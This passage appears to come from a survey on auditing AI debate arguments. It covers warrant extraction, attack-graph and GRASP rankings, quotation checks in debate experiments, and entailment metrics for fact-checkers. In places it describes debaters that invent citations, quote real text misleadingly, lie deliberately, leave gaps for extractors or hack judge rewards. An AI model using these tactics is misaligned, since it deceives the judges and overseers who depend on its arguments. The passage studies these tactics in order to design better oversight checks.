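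WarrantScore's program tries up to three times to produce an acceptable warrant. If all three attempts fail, it gives the claim-evidence pair full marks, on the assumption that a claim with evidence is logically connected to that evidence. An audit should do the opposite, because a step probably fails if nobody can write an acceptable warrant for it.

A generous extractor could lead the auditor to pass an argument that the debater never made. For the Mill Street passage, it might write the warrant as "If injuries per ride fall on a street after lanes open, and nothing else that affects injuries has changed, the lanes are the reason." A judge would probably accept this rule. But the debater never said that nothing else had changed, and if the city also lowered its speed limit that year, the condition is false. The map would show a good warrant and hide the argument's weakest point, which is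 its failure to rule out other causes.

GroundWork's extraction could repair a debater's argument while mapping it. In a second pass, the language model checks each extracted warrant against its claim and evidence, and can confirm, reject or modify it. It can also adjust how strongly the claim is qualified. An analyst who wants the best case that a set of documents can support may welcome these repairs, but an auditor needs to know what the debater's original text supported.

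An extractor can also make the opposite mistake. It could attribute to the Mill Street debater the rule that whatever happens before injuries fall must have caused the fall, and the audit would then reject an argument that the debater could have defended. A more accurate extractor would not fully solve this problem. As Hitchcock argued, an argument usually has no single correct warrant, so someone has to ask the debater which one it meant.

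One safeguard is to have the debater confirm the map before its opponent attacks it. The debater should write down its own warrant before seeing the map, because otherwise it has an incentive to adopt the extractor's warrant if that one is better. The auditor can then compare the two. Once the debater has confirmed a warrant, it should have to defend it like any other claim. For example, if it accepts the condition that nothing else changed, its opponent can point to a change in the speed limit.

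Later in a debate, the opponent can use cross-examination to ask an earlier copy of the debater which rule it was relying on.

If the verdict serves as a training reward, the auditor also has to decide which version to reward. Rewarding the repaired argument would teach the debater that it can leave gaps for the extractor to fill. Scoring the original text and the confirmed map separately would avoid this but would require a second audit.

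### An editable map

GroundWork shows how to keep track of who contributed what. It is meant for lawyers, medical researchers and others who have to build arguments from collections of documents, not for debates.

The tool keeps the graph extracted from the documents unchanged and gives the user a working copy to edit, so corrections don't erase what the extractor found. Each node in the working copy includes its text, its source and whether the user has confirmed, questioned or rejected it. The language model can suggest new nodes and links, but they enter the working copy only when a person accepts them. If a later edit invalidates one of the model's summaries, the tool marks it as out of date.

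To demonstrate GroundWork, Vink and colleagues wrote a scenario in which a researcher examines the claim that a redesigned cancer drug helps patients when doctors add it to an existing therapy. The tool finds sixteen pieces of evidence for the claim and four against. But twelve of the sixteen come from four studies that tested redesigned drugs in mice. In the trial with patients, 27.7% responded to the combination and 36.0% to the existing therapy alone.

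The case for the drug therefore depends on the warrant that results in mice carry over to patients. None of the papers states it, so GroundWork marks it as inferred. The researcher ends up with a narrower claim about mice.

Counting links is an unreliable way to reach a verdict. Four mouse studies can produce a dozen supporting nodes that all depend on the same doubtful step. Supporting nodes can also differ in weight, which a map that records only support and attack would not show. When Vink and colleagues showed the tool to four professionals, an attorney among them said that a Supreme Court ruling outweighs any number of lower-court rulings.

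A debate would need different editing rights. Each debater could accept or correct the map of its own argument, but a judge that could add warrants might end up ruling on its own reasoning.

### From a map to a verdict

If a map contains only supporting links, the auditor can check each one and apply an aggregation rule, such as requiring every sub-claim to hold. But debates also contain objections, replies to them, and further replies. Phan Minh Dung's *On the Acceptability of Arguments* (1995) gives a standard way to work out which arguments survive the objections.

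Dung's attack graph consists of a set of arguments and a list of which ones attack which. Each argument is a single node, whatever claims, evidence and warrants it contains. A set of arguments defends an argument if, for every attacker of that argument, something in the set attacks the attacker. The grounded extension is the smallest set that contains exactly the arguments it defends. One can find it as follows:

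1. Accept every argument that has no attackers.
2. Reject every argument that an accepted argument attacks.
3. Accept every argument that has only rejected attackers.
4. Repeat the last two steps until nothing changes.

The accepted arguments are the grounded extension. Any argument that is neither accepted nor rejected stays undecided.

Suppose the debate about Mill Street produces four arguments:

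| Argument | Content | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A | The lanes made the street safer, because injuries per thousand rides fell | – |
| B | Injuries fell all over the city because of a new speed limit | A |
| C | The speed limit took effect only after the second year had ended | B |
| D | The city had already tried out the limit on some streets | C |

D has no attackers, so it is accepted, and C is rejected. B then has no surviving attacker, so B is accepted and A is rejected. The grounded extension is {B, D}, and the argument for the lanes fails. Without D, the extension would be {A, C}, and the argument would succeed.

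The method makes it easy to trace why an argument failed, but it accepts any argument that nobody challenges. D would be accepted even if the debater had made up the trial. The method also ignores how strong an attack is. A trial on a few streets is weak evidence that the speed limit explains a fall in injuries across the whole city, yet D defeats C completely.

The grounded extension is also cautious. If two arguments attack each other and nothing else attacks either, both remain undecided. The procedure starts from unattacked arguments, so if every argument in a debate has an attacker, the grounded extension is empty.

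### Ranking arguments by the attacks on them

Misra and colleagues propose GRASP, a method in which a language model reads the arguments two at a time and scores how strongly one attacks the other, from 0 to 1. A fixed formula then turns these scores into a ranking, so the model never has to judge the debate as a whole.

Every argument starts with a strength of 1. The program then repeatedly recalculates the strength *s* of each argument *j*:

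*s*ⱼ = (1 + β Σₖ *D*ₖⱼ *s*ₖ) / (1 + α Σᵢ *W*ᵢⱼ *s*ᵢ)

Here *W*ᵢⱼ is the strength of *i*'s attack on *j*, so strong attackers lower *j*'s score. *D*ₖⱼ measures how much *k* defends *j* by attacking *j*'s attackers. For each attacker, the program multiplies the strength of *k*'s attack on it by the strength of its attack on *j*, then adds up the results. The constants α and β set how much attacks and defenses count. In practice, the program moves only part of the way to the new value each time, which makes the calculation more stable without changing where it settles.

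Misra and colleagues work through a chain of the same shape as the Mill Street example. B's attack on A and C's attack on B have full strength, but D's attack on C has a strength of only 0.3. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the scores settle as follows:

- D has no attackers and stays at 1.
- C falls to 1 / (1 + 0.3) = 0.769.
- B gets a little help from D and ends at (1 + 0.5 × 0.3) / (1 + 0.769) = 0.650.
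- A gets more help from C and ends at (1 + 0.5 × 0.769) / (1 + 0.650) = 0.839.

A now ranks above B, whereas the grounded extension accepted B and rejected A. GRASP arguably gives the better answer, because D is a poor objection to C. But the result depends on the model's score of 0.3 for D's attack. With a score above about 0.51, B would have ranked above A.

The main result for GRASP is that different models rank arguments more similarly when they use it. Misra and colleagues had six models rank the arguments in 300 computer-generated debates, and measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. When the models ranked the arguments directly, tau was 0.34 for arguments written independently and 0.31 for arguments written in turn. With GRASP, it was about 0.62 for both. Explaining to the models what kind of strength to look for, without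 GRASP, raised tau only to 0.39 for the independent arguments and lowered it to 0.06 for the others.

Agreement doesn't show that the rankings are right, and GRASP is not presented as a measure of truth or persuasiveness. Its rankings nearly match a list of the arguments from least to most attacked, with a correlation of about −0.96 between rank and the total strength of incoming attacks. An argument can avoid attacks because it is sound or because it barely addresses what is in dispute.

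One debate was about adding a binding "None of the Above" option to national ballots. In the GRASP rankings of four of the six models, the top argument was that election technology could easily handle such an option. When the models ranked the arguments directly, they placed this one from 5th to 20th out of 20. The argument is hard to dispute, but it gives little reason to adopt the option. The evasive debaters in OpenAI's experiments might have done well under this kind of ranking.

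### What the dense graphs suggest

The attack scores also raise doubts. For four of the debates, Misra and colleagues report that GPT-5.2 Chat gave about 57% to 65% of possible attacks a score above zero (the graph's density).

These debates have ten arguments on each side, which makes 380 possible attacks, 200 of them between opposing sides. If every argument attacked all its opponents and none of its allies, the density would be 0.53, so GPT-5.2 Chat must have scored some arguments as attacking others on their own side. In a debate about breaking up technology monopolies, some of the other models produced densities of 0.95 to 0.98, so they marked attacks in about nine out of ten pairs of allies.

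The instructions required a score of zero when one argument supports another or is unrelated to it, but the models most likely count almost any difference in position or emphasis as an attack. Many of these attacks are weak, with average scores of 0.26 to 0.37 across the four debates, and arguments on the same side can contradict each other. Opposing arguments also conflict in that they recommend different policies. But an auditor wants to know which claim or step an objection damages, and a score for general opposition doesn't identify it.

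Dropping weak attacks doesn't fully solve the problem. The models' scores were mostly well correlated, but when Misra and colleagues drew only the attacks scored above 0.6 in the monopoly debate, the six graphs looked clearly different. Requiring the model to name the sentence or inference under attack, as the OpenAI rules required of debaters, might help, and would also make wrong links easier to spot.

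### Overall quality scores

Many evaluations skip the map and ask a person or a model how good an argument is. The answer depends on what "good" means. *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language* (Wachsmuth et al., 2017) distinguishes three qualities. An argument is cogent if its premises are acceptable, relevant to the conclusion and sufficient to support it. It is effective if it persuades its audience. It is reasonable if it helps to resolve the issue in a way the audience should accept, which includes dealing with expected counterarguments.

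The Mill Street passage could be effective with readers who like cycling. It is not cogent, because it does not rule out a fall in injuries across the city, and it is not reasonable, because it ignores this obvious objection. An audit should look for cogency and reasonableness. Rewarding a debater for winning encourages effectiveness with one particular judge, so a single quality score could rise while the arguments get worse.

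Tests of early chatbots showed that a persuasive argument can be logically weak. In *How susceptible are LLMs to Logical Fallacies?*, Payandeh, Pluth and colleagues (2023) had one model try to persuade another of 200 controversial claims, either with ordinary arguments or with the help of a model that inserted fallacies. The fallacious arguments convinced GPT-3.5 41% more often than the logical ones, and GPT-4 69% more often.

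Human ratings are an imperfect standard for testing models because raters often disagree. Gupta and colleagues' experts accepted fewer than half of the human-written warrants. In the peer-review data, several people rated each review, and Mori and colleagues used the highest rating. This gives each review a single score, but the score reflects only the most generous judgment.

The 2025 edition of Touché, a competition for systems that argue, compared model and human ratings of debate replies. Systems retrieved arguments from a collection and used them to answer a simulated opponent. Annotators judged whether each reply met four standards from the philosophy of language: quantity (says enough but not too much), quality (is truthful and has support), relation (is relevant) and manner (is clear). In a second task, models tried to predict the annotators' judgments.

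*DS@GT ARC at Touché* (Miyaguchi and Johnston, 2026) analyzes the performance of six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, all released by mid-2025. The models judged quality very poorly, with an average F1 score of 0.244. F1 combines the share of passed replies that deserved to pass with the share of deserving replies that passed, and a perfect judge scores 1. A baseline that apparently passed every reply scored 0.38 on quality. It also beat all six models across the four standards together, scoring 0.67 against the best model's 0.64.

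A pass from one of these models was slight evidence that a reply did not meet the quality standard. Annotators judged that about 24% of all replies met the standard, compared with only 15% to 18% of the replies that the models passed.

In one exchange, the simulated opponent argued that the Earth is not flat, and the system was supposed to challenge this. Its reply briefly questioned whether photographs from space are enough, but then gave further evidence that the Earth is round. The annotators failed the reply on all four standards because it argued for the opponent's side, while all six models passed it on all four.

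Asking several models doesn't remove this kind of error. Their scores were strongly correlated, especially among models from the same company, so they tended to make the same mistakes. Miyaguchi and Johnston suggest splitting the quality score into factual accuracy, support from evidence, valid reasoning and usefulness in the debate. That would make the score more like an audit of the argument's parts.

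The debater's own confidence is not a reliable substitute either. In *The Confident Liar*, Keramati, Cheok and colleagues (2026) had two copies of GPT-4o-mini argue about how to grade essays, one supporting a grade and the other acting as critic. GPT-5-mini scored their justifications and use of evidence, and the researchers compared these scores with the probabilities GPT-4o-mini assigned to its own words as it wrote. Even with the best of many confidence measures, the correlation averaged only 0.34 for the supporting side and 0.18 for the critic. The results are preliminary and do not include a check of GPT-5-mini's scores against human ratings or correct grades.

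In *Minority Sentinel*, He, Qiao and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can pick out the right argument after reading a whole discussion. They used a setup often called multi-agent debate, in which several models discuss a question and then vote, without opposing debaters or a judge. Three models discussed 1,754 questions with known answers and split two against one on 686 of them. The model in the minority was right on 175 of those.

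GPT-4o then read the discussions and could overrule the majority. It did so correctly 70 times and wrongly 94 times, so the final answers were worse than the majority's. The minority was right in 26% of all the splits but in 43% of those where GPT-4o sided with it. GPT-4o therefore had some ability to tell when the minority was right, but overruling the majority helps only if it is right more than half the time.

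A small statistical model did better, with 39 correct reversals and 9 wrong ones. It relied most on how often participants had endorsed each other's reasoning. It also used GPT-4o's assessments of the arguments, but without them it still made 32 correct reversals and 7 wrong ones. He et al. chose the model's threshold for each set of questions using the same answers they tested it on, so these figures are probably somewhat optimistic.

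Its mistakes also show how a wrong argument can look like a good one. In three of the nine wrong reversals, the question was ambiguous. In the other six, the majority was right and argued reasonably, but the minority model stuck to its position, brought in seemingly new arguments or sounded confident, just as models did when they were right.

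## Checking that the evidence is real and fairly quoted

A map of an argument shows which evidence a debater offers for each claim, but not whether that evidence exists. This is easiest to check when the debater quotes a document the auditor has, because a program can search the document for the quoted words. The best-known debate experiments relied on this check. The check catches invented quotations, but a debater can still mislead the judge with real ones.

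### What an exact match proves

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, checked quotations by simple text matching. The debaters could read a science-fiction story that the judge could not, and they put tags around any words they quoted from it. A program searched the story for each tagged quotation, ignoring punctuation and capitalization, and marked the quotation as verified if it found the words and unverified if it did not. It did not check untagged quotations. The researchers told the judge to trust only verified quotations.

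A match between a quotation and its source shows only that the words occur there. Suppose a police report on Mill Street contains the sentence "Injuries fell from twelve to seven, but roadworks closed the street for five months." A debater who quotes it as "injuries fell from twelve to three" will fail the check, but one who quotes only the first six words will pass, even though the rest of the sentence undermines the point.

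The program also doesn't check who is speaking. A lie told by a character in a story will match, and so will a sentence that a report quotes only to reject. Because the program strips punctuation, the question "The lanes worked?" will match the statement "The lanes worked."

A failed match doesn't prove that the debater made something up. An honest debater's quote will also fail to match if the debater replaces a long clause with an ellipsis or corrects a spelling mistake.

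Even a complete and accurate quotation may have little to do with the question. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the question is what showed a space pilot's humility. The wrong answer was the pilot's behavior when he received a gold watch. The writer defending it accurately quoted a line saying that the pilot would have preferred a more tangible reward, which doesn't show humility. String matching can't determine whether a real quotation supports a claim, so that has to be checked separately.

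### Debates about stories the judge cannot read

Most of the evidence on verified quotations comes from experiments between 2022 and 2024, in which the debaters were humans or GPT-4-generation models. The questions came from QuALITY, a multiple-choice reading test about long texts, many of them old science-fiction stories. The experimenters usually kept the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, and had one debater argue for each.

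The earliest results were negative. Parrish and colleagues paid writers to argue for each answer and choose up to three short extracts as support. Judges had 90 seconds and could consult the whole story. The extracts made them more accurate, but the arguments had no clear effect, and judges did best when they saw the extracts alone. A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), added counterarguments and allowed up to five minutes per judgment. Judges were right 74.8% of the time with extracts alone, 72.8% after also reading the arguments and 72.2% after reading the counterarguments as well. These differences were not statistically significant.

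Michael and colleagues then hid the story from the judge completely and let the judge question the debaters and decide when to stop. Each debater could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 of certified quotations. A side panel listed the quotations in story order so the judge could see how they fitted together. With human debaters, this setup produced the first clear gain over consultancy.

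Khan and colleagues got a similar result with models. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo debated for three rounds. Each copy wrote 16 versions of every speech, and another model picked the version most likely to persuade the judge.

| Debaters and judge | Judge sees only the question | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, judged by people (2023) | – | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4, judged by people (2023) | – | 80% | 78% |
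| GPT-4-Turbo, judged by people (2024) | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, judged by GPT-4-Turbo (2024) | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Poor use of evidence probably explains part of GPT-4's failure in 2023. Two GPT-4 debaters together produced about 127 characters of new quotations per round, compared with 362 for two people. Of what the GPT-4 debaters quoted, 35% was material they had already used.

Khan and colleagues also tested what the quotations contributed. When debaters could write arguments but not quote, the AI judge became less accurate, because the debater with the wrong answer could lie more easily. The judge was most accurate when it saw only quotations, so the written arguments apparently helped the wrong side more than the right one. Human judges seem to have sensed this too, since 81% of those who answered a survey said they relied mostly on the quotations.

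AI judges sometimes gave weight to quotations marked unverified, despite instructions not to. It would be safer to send a quotation that fails verification back to the debater for correction, and to remove it if the corrected version also fails.

### Finding evidence or checking it

If the judge can't read the story, a debater can help just by finding the right passage. Elasky and colleagues therefore think that some of the gain in these experiments came from retrieving evidence rather than from better checking. They note that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, found that debate beat a judge answering alone on questions about a hidden text, but results were mixed on tasks such as mathematics and coding, where the debaters had no private information.

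The most detailed evidence comes from *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, which compared four ways of presenting the arguments to a judge who could not read the story:

| What the judge reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| A case for one answer | 68% |
| A case for each answer, judged separately and then combined | 72% |
| Both cases side by side | 75% |
| A debate in which each side can reply | 77% |

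Seven points of the nine-point accuracy gap between consultancy and debate came from hearing the case for both answers, and only two from letting the debaters respond to each other. Judges were as accurate after debates with a single round, in which nobody could reply, as after debates with two. Training a debater to win made it quote more. By the end of training, its speeches contained 96% more quoted words than before.

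But giving the judge more of the story can't by itself explain the gain. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, consultants quoted more per round than the two debaters combined and revealed 5.8% of the story on average, compared with 3.5% in debates, yet judges did worse in consultancies. A dishonest consultant can quote at length while avoiding the one passage that would refute it. In 74% of the consultancies that Khan and colleagues' human judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of the consultant. The judge couldn't tell whether the consultant was hiding contrary evidence or there was none.

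An opponent seems to help mainly because it has a reason to look for what the other side left out. An auditor of evidence needs that incentive, so this supports using debate to check evidence more than it supports the original hope for debate, that a judge can follow an attack on reasoning too hard for the judge to assess alone.

Elasky and colleagues' 2026 experiments on code and logic puzzles test that hope more directly, because the judge sees the whole problem and the proposed answer. In the three pairs of models where the critic helped, the share of wrong answers that the judge endorsed fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. A critic could, for example, give an input on which the proposed program fails. The judge can check this evidence without a source by working through the example.

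### When debaters cite outside sources

A debater arguing about medicine or policy will usually cite papers, news reports and statistics rather than quote from one fixed document, so someone has to find and read each source before checking quotes against it. The source may also be wrong or out of date, whereas in the story experiments the text determined what was true.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debates of this kind on 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against journal articles. Two GPT-4o debaters, or one GPT-4o consultant, received relevant sources and had to cite them. The judges were 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with skeptical ones. They judged each claim before and after three rounds of discussion.

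| Judges | Before and after debate | Before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Skeptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate helped both groups by about seven points. Its advantage over consultancy was large for mainstream judges but not statistically significant for skeptical ones.

The consultancy results show that cited sources do little to protect a reader who hears only one side. When a judge started with the right answer and a consultant with real sources to cite argued for the wrong one, the judge still had the right answer at the end only 49% of the time. The experiment measured judges' verdicts and confidence, so these figures don't show how accurately the debaters described their sources.

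He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Debating Truth*, used debate for fact-checking. In their system, DebateCV, two models argue for and against a claim using the same collection of evidence, and a third, the moderator, decides whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it, conflicts or is insufficient. They illustrate three kinds of error that a single model made without a debate:

- It misread the evidence. The claim was that the US Senate confirmed Amy Coney Barrett to the Supreme Court on October 26, 2020. Some sources mentioned October 27, the day she took office, and the model concluded that the evidence conflicted.
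- It overlooked direct evidence. The claim was that New Zealand's abortion law doesn't require medical care for babies born alive. The model accepted this because legislators had rejected an amendment that would have required such care. But the law already contained the duty, and they had rejected the amendment as redundant.
- It speculated. The claim was that an Australian state premier had sold water rights to China. The model rejected it because the premier had said he would not change his approach to China, which says nothing about whether a sale took place.

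In all three cases, the evidence was real, and checking for exact matches would have found no problem. The debate led to the right verdict each time, but in the water case both debaters also speculated, and only the moderator noticed. These examples were chosen, so they don't show how common each error is.

Debate improved accuracy only slightly overall. On 500 claims, DebateCV with a trained moderator was right 83.4% of the time with the evidence human fact-checkers had used, compared with 80.4% for a trained single model. With evidence from an automatic search, the figures were 72.0% and 70.2%. Having the right evidence therefore mattered much more than debating it. Without special training, a GPT-4o moderator reached 75.8% with the fact-checkers' evidence, hardly better than the 75.2% for two cooperating GPT-4o agents. However, DebateCV's debaters in this test were a smaller model.

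Debate could also make clear evidence look disputed. With an untrained Llama 3.1 moderator and evidence from the search, DebateCV reported conflicting evidence for 26.2% of the claims where that verdict was wrong, about twice the single model's rate. Training the moderator reduced the rate to 1.5%. A debater can nearly always find an objection to a source, and an inexperienced judge may take the objection itself as a sign that the evidence is weak.

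Both studies gave the debaters sources, so they had less need to invent any. There seem to be no published figures yet on how often current models invent or misuse citations when they have to find their own sources for a debate. Invented and misused citations may also become more common during training if the judge rewards citations without checking them.

### The order of the checks

It makes sense to do the cheap checks first, because there is no point in studying the context of a quotation that doesn't exist.

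1. Pair each quotation with its source and with the claim it is meant to support.
2. Find the source, confirm that its author, title and date are as the debater gave them, and save a copy.
3. Match the words. If they nearly match, show the debater both versions and ask for a correction.
4. Read the surrounding text to see who is speaking, what period it covers and whether it adds any exceptions.
5. Let the opponent add passages that the debater left out, and put these through the same checks.
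6. Show the judge the quotations that survive, together with enough of the surrounding text to understand them.

Pairing each quotation with its citation is difficult when a paragraph cites several sources. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), a benchmark for detecting invented legal citations, treats this as a separate task. A model receives an extract from a legal document and one of the citations in it, and must return only the quoted words that belong to that citation, or "None" if there are none. In one example, the document quotes a court's phrase "deliberate, clear, and unambiguous" and later repeats it without the second comma. A program that compared every character would reject one version, while one that ignored punctuation would accept both.

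If the answer is "None", the debater has paraphrased its source, so there is no quotation to match against it. The auditor should then ask for the exact sentence the debater is relying on, because otherwise debaters could avoid the check by never quoting anything.

Reading the text around a quotation includes checking dates, because a debater could quote an outdated figure accurately. He et al. describe an earlier fact-checking system that rejected the claim that 52% of Nigerians live in urban areas. The system relied on a figure of 36% from 2008, although its search had also found a newer source that gave 52%.

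### Missing sources

When a search doesn't find a source, the debater may have invented it or got its title wrong. The auditor can ask for a copy or a better reference. If the debater can't provide one, the auditor should strike out the source and check whether the remaining evidence still supports the claim. The auditor should do the same with a source that exists but that nobody involved can read. For example, if a debater in the Mill Street debate cites a hospital study that nobody can find, the police counts may still support its claim.

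*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* uses a stricter rule for mathematics, where neither the debaters nor the judge can look anything up. A debater may rely on standard undergraduate facts, but if its solution depends on a more advanced result it doesn't prove, the judge must treat the solution as incorrect. The judge's instructions warn that the debater might cite results that don't exist.

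This means the debater gains nothing by inventing a theorem, but it also penalizes correct solutions that rely on real theorems. That may be acceptable in training. In an audit, it would be more accurate to record that the debater has not shown its answer to be correct.

It is less clear how heavily to penalize a debater caught inventing evidence. Michael and colleagues didn't tell their judges to punish lies severely, but judges usually ruled against a debater caught in an obvious one. This habit is sensible, but it can lead them to the wrong answer. Some debaters defending the right answer misread the story, and at least one lied deliberately because it seemed likely to help. An invented quotation is a good reason to distrust the debater's unchecked evidence.

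### How the opponent can supply the missing context

In one of the two-turn debates, the question was what mainly concerned an alien ship that had trapped some people. The writer defending the wrong answer said the ship wanted to deliver its passengers unharmed to bounty hunters. The writer supported this with a real quotation, in which the machine says its masters will be displeased if the passengers arrive damaged, and claimed that such a demand was typical of bounty hunters.

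The opposing writer pointed out that the story never mentions bounty hunters and quoted another line, in which the machine says, "My masters merely wish to question and examine you." A judge who knew only the first quotation might have found the bounty hunters plausible. The second quotation explains why the masters want the passengers unharmed, and the judge can verify it the same way.

The opponent needs a chance to check the evidence. Michael and colleagues found that in a quarter of the debates their judges got wrong, the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other's evidence. They suggest requiring at least one more round. The same rule could apply whenever a debater introduces a new source, so that nobody can save a misleading quotation for the last speech.

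The opponent also has to find the right passage. In 67% of the debates that Khan and colleagues' human judges got wrong, the debater with the right answer had chosen its quotations poorly. Often the story contained a line that clearly proved its case or disproved a claim by the other side, but the debater never used it. Stronger models will probably search better, but the other side will also get better at choosing misleading quotations. Even if the opponent doesn't object to a quotation, the auditor has to read the text around it.

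## Checking that the evidence supports the claim

A debater can accurately quote a real source for a claim that the quotation doesn't support. A judge may not notice this if the claim is true. Suppose a debater correctly says that the lanes on Mill Street opened in May 2023, and quotes a report that the council approved them in May 2022. A judge who already knows the opening date will probably accept the claim, even though the quotation doesn't show when the lanes opened.

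*The Warrant Gap* (Dey and Collomosse, 2026) uses its title phrase for the difference between reaching the right verdict and having evidence that supports it. The paper studies automatic fact-checkers, which read a claim and some documents, decide whether the documents support the claim, and cite a passage. In one real example, the fact-checker correctly answers "supported" but cites a passage that supports a different date. Dey and Collomosse use "warrant" to mean the cited text itself, whereas in Toulmin's model it means the rule that connects evidence to a claim.

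### Measuring the gap

Benchmarks for fact-checkers usually count only correct verdicts. Dey and Collomosse also test whether the cited text entails the claim. A text entails a claim if the claim must be true whenever the text is. "Seven cyclists were injured on Mill Street last year" entails that cyclists were injured there last year, but not that the street is dangerous. Small language models trained for this task, known as natural language inference, estimate whether one text entails another, contradicts it or does neither.

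The Warranted Supports Proportion, or WSP, is the share of "supported" verdicts that pass this test:

WSP = |{*i* ∈ *S* : *w*ᵢ entails *c*ᵢ}| / |*S*|

Here *S* is the set of claims the system marked as supported, *c*ᵢ is one of those claims, and *w*ᵢ is the text cited for it. A verdict without a usable citation still counts in the denominator, so it lowers the score.

Suppose a system checks five claims about Mill Street. It marks these four as supported, and all four are true:

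| Claim | Cited text | Entailed? |
|---|---|---|
| Police recorded seven injuries to cyclists in the year after the lanes opened | "Police recorded seven injuries to cyclists in the year after the lanes opened." | Yes |
| The lanes opened in May 2023 | "The council approved the lanes in May 2022." | No |
| The city paid for the lanes | "Councillors discussed the cost of the lanes." | No |
| Roadworks closed the street for five months | None | No |

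The fifth claim is false, and the system correctly marks it as unsupported. The system's accuracy is 100% (5/5), but its WSP is 25% (1/4).

A high WSP doesn't mean much by itself either. If the system had marked only the first claim as supported, its WSP would have been 100% and its accuracy 40%. Dey and Collomosse therefore report both figures.

Among the small open models tested, which had 4 to 14 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 8B was right about 67.4% of the claims in DP, a collection in which each claim comes with several retrieved documents. But only 29.7% of its "supported" verdicts cited text that passed the entailment test.

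Some of the other 70% may still have had support, because Llama sometimes failed to give a usable citation and the test is strict. Dey and Collomosse compared the test with human annotations in two other collections, FEVER (claims about facts in Wikipedia) and SciFact (claims about scientific findings). They report the AUC, the chance that a verdict the annotators agreed with gets a higher entailment score than one they rejected. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect test 1. The AUC was 0.92 for 2,036 verdicts from SIFT, the method they propose, and 0.83 for models that simply gave a verdict and a citation, as Llama did.

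A pass is good evidence that the claim is supported. Annotators agreed with 97.8% of the SIFT verdicts that passed, compared with 76% of all SIFT's "supported" verdicts. A fail is weaker evidence that support is missing, because the test also fails many verdicts that annotators agree with. For models prompted directly, only 58.5% of the verdicts that annotators agreed with passed, along with 8.2% of those they rejected. If the same rates held for DP, Llama's pass rate of 29.7% would mean that annotators would agree with about 43% of its verdicts.

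But nobody has measured those rates on DP. In FEVER and SciFact, the systems received a single relevant sentence for each claim, so they could hardly cite the wrong document. The high AUC shows that the test can detect whether a clean sentence supports a claim, which is easier than judging passages selected from many documents. Dey and Collomosse also had Gemini 2.5 Flash audit a sample of verdicts by another small model, Qwen3 4B, without seeing their entailment scores. Gemini rated 45% of the DP verdicts as adequately supported, give or take 16 points. So the gap on this collection is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

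### Four ways that cited text can fail

Dey and Collomosse sort unsupported verdicts by what went wrong. The examples below all concern the claim that cycling on Mill Street became safer after the lanes opened:

| Failure | What the debater cites |
|---|---|
| Wrong entity | A report that cycling became safer on Mill Lane, a different street |
| Wrong predicate | A report that cycling on Mill Street became more popular |
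| Parts supported only separately | One article saying that lanes opened on Mill Street, and another saying that cycling became safer, but in a different city |
| Undercutter | A police summary saying that cycling on Mill Street became safer, from a year in which roadworks closed the street for five months |

A wrong date or quantity can also be a wrong predicate, as in the quotation about May 2022. An auditor can often find this kind of mistake, or a wrong entity, by comparing the claim with the passage.

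The mismatch between the two articles is harder to see, because each one supports part of the claim. The auditor has to check that they describe the same events. A debater can still legitimately combine evidence from several documents, such as one police report that gives the injuries before the lanes opened and another that gives those afterwards.

An undercutter may not appear in the cited passage. If the police summary doesn't mention the roadworks, comparing it with the claim won't reveal the problem. Dey and Collomosse don't expect their method to catch such cases. Someone has to know about the roadworks or have a reason to look for them.

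### How splitting a claim can damage the check

Dey and Collomosse first tried checking complicated claims piece by piece, dividing them according to six questions: who, what, when, where, why and how. This usually lowered accuracy. The largest drop was 27.6 points, for Gemma 2 9B on FEVER.

The pieces lose the meaning that the rest of the claim gave them. If a system splits "The lanes on Mill Street opened in May 2023" into "lanes opened", "Mill Street" and "May 2023", the date is no longer connected to the opening. The system might accept a sentence about an election in May 2023 as support for the date. It might also reject a good source that says "they opened that spring", because this makes sense only alongside the rest of the claim. A mistake about one piece can change the verdict on the whole claim. The losses on FEVER were large because most of its claims are short, so their pieces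 contain very little information.

SIFT, which stands for Structured Inference with Facet-level Tracing, keeps the split but adds a check against the full claim:

1. The model decides which of the six questions the claim answers.
2. For each one, it copies out any passages that support or contradict that part of the claim.
3. It combines the results into a provisional verdict.
4. It looks for a passage that supports or contradicts the claim as a whole. If it finds one that conflicts with the provisional verdict, it changes the verdict.

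Splitting lowered accuracy in ten of the twelve combinations of model and collection. Across those ten, SIFT recovered 53.2% of the lost accuracy. The share recovered ranged from about 77% for Qwen3 4B to 21% for Llama.

Dey and Collomosse also tried splitting each claim into standalone facts, using only as many as the claim contained. This worked better on FEVER than SIFT did:

| Method, on FEVER | Qwen3 4B: accuracy / WSP | Gemma 2 9B: accuracy / WSP |
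|---|---|---|
| No splitting | 88.2% / 68.7% | 88.7% / 49.7% |
| Six fixed questions | 64.6% / 56.1% | 61.1% / 50.5% |
| SIFT | 84.5% / 72.6% | 78.7% / 59.3% |
| Standalone facts | 87.2% / 71.0% | 93.3% / 68.1% |

So the damage comes mainly from forcing every claim into the same form. The fixed questions help with auditing because they show which part of a claim lacks evidence, which is why Dey and Collomosse kept them. But an auditor who only wants to know whether the evidence supports the claim should probably choose the pieces to suit each claim.

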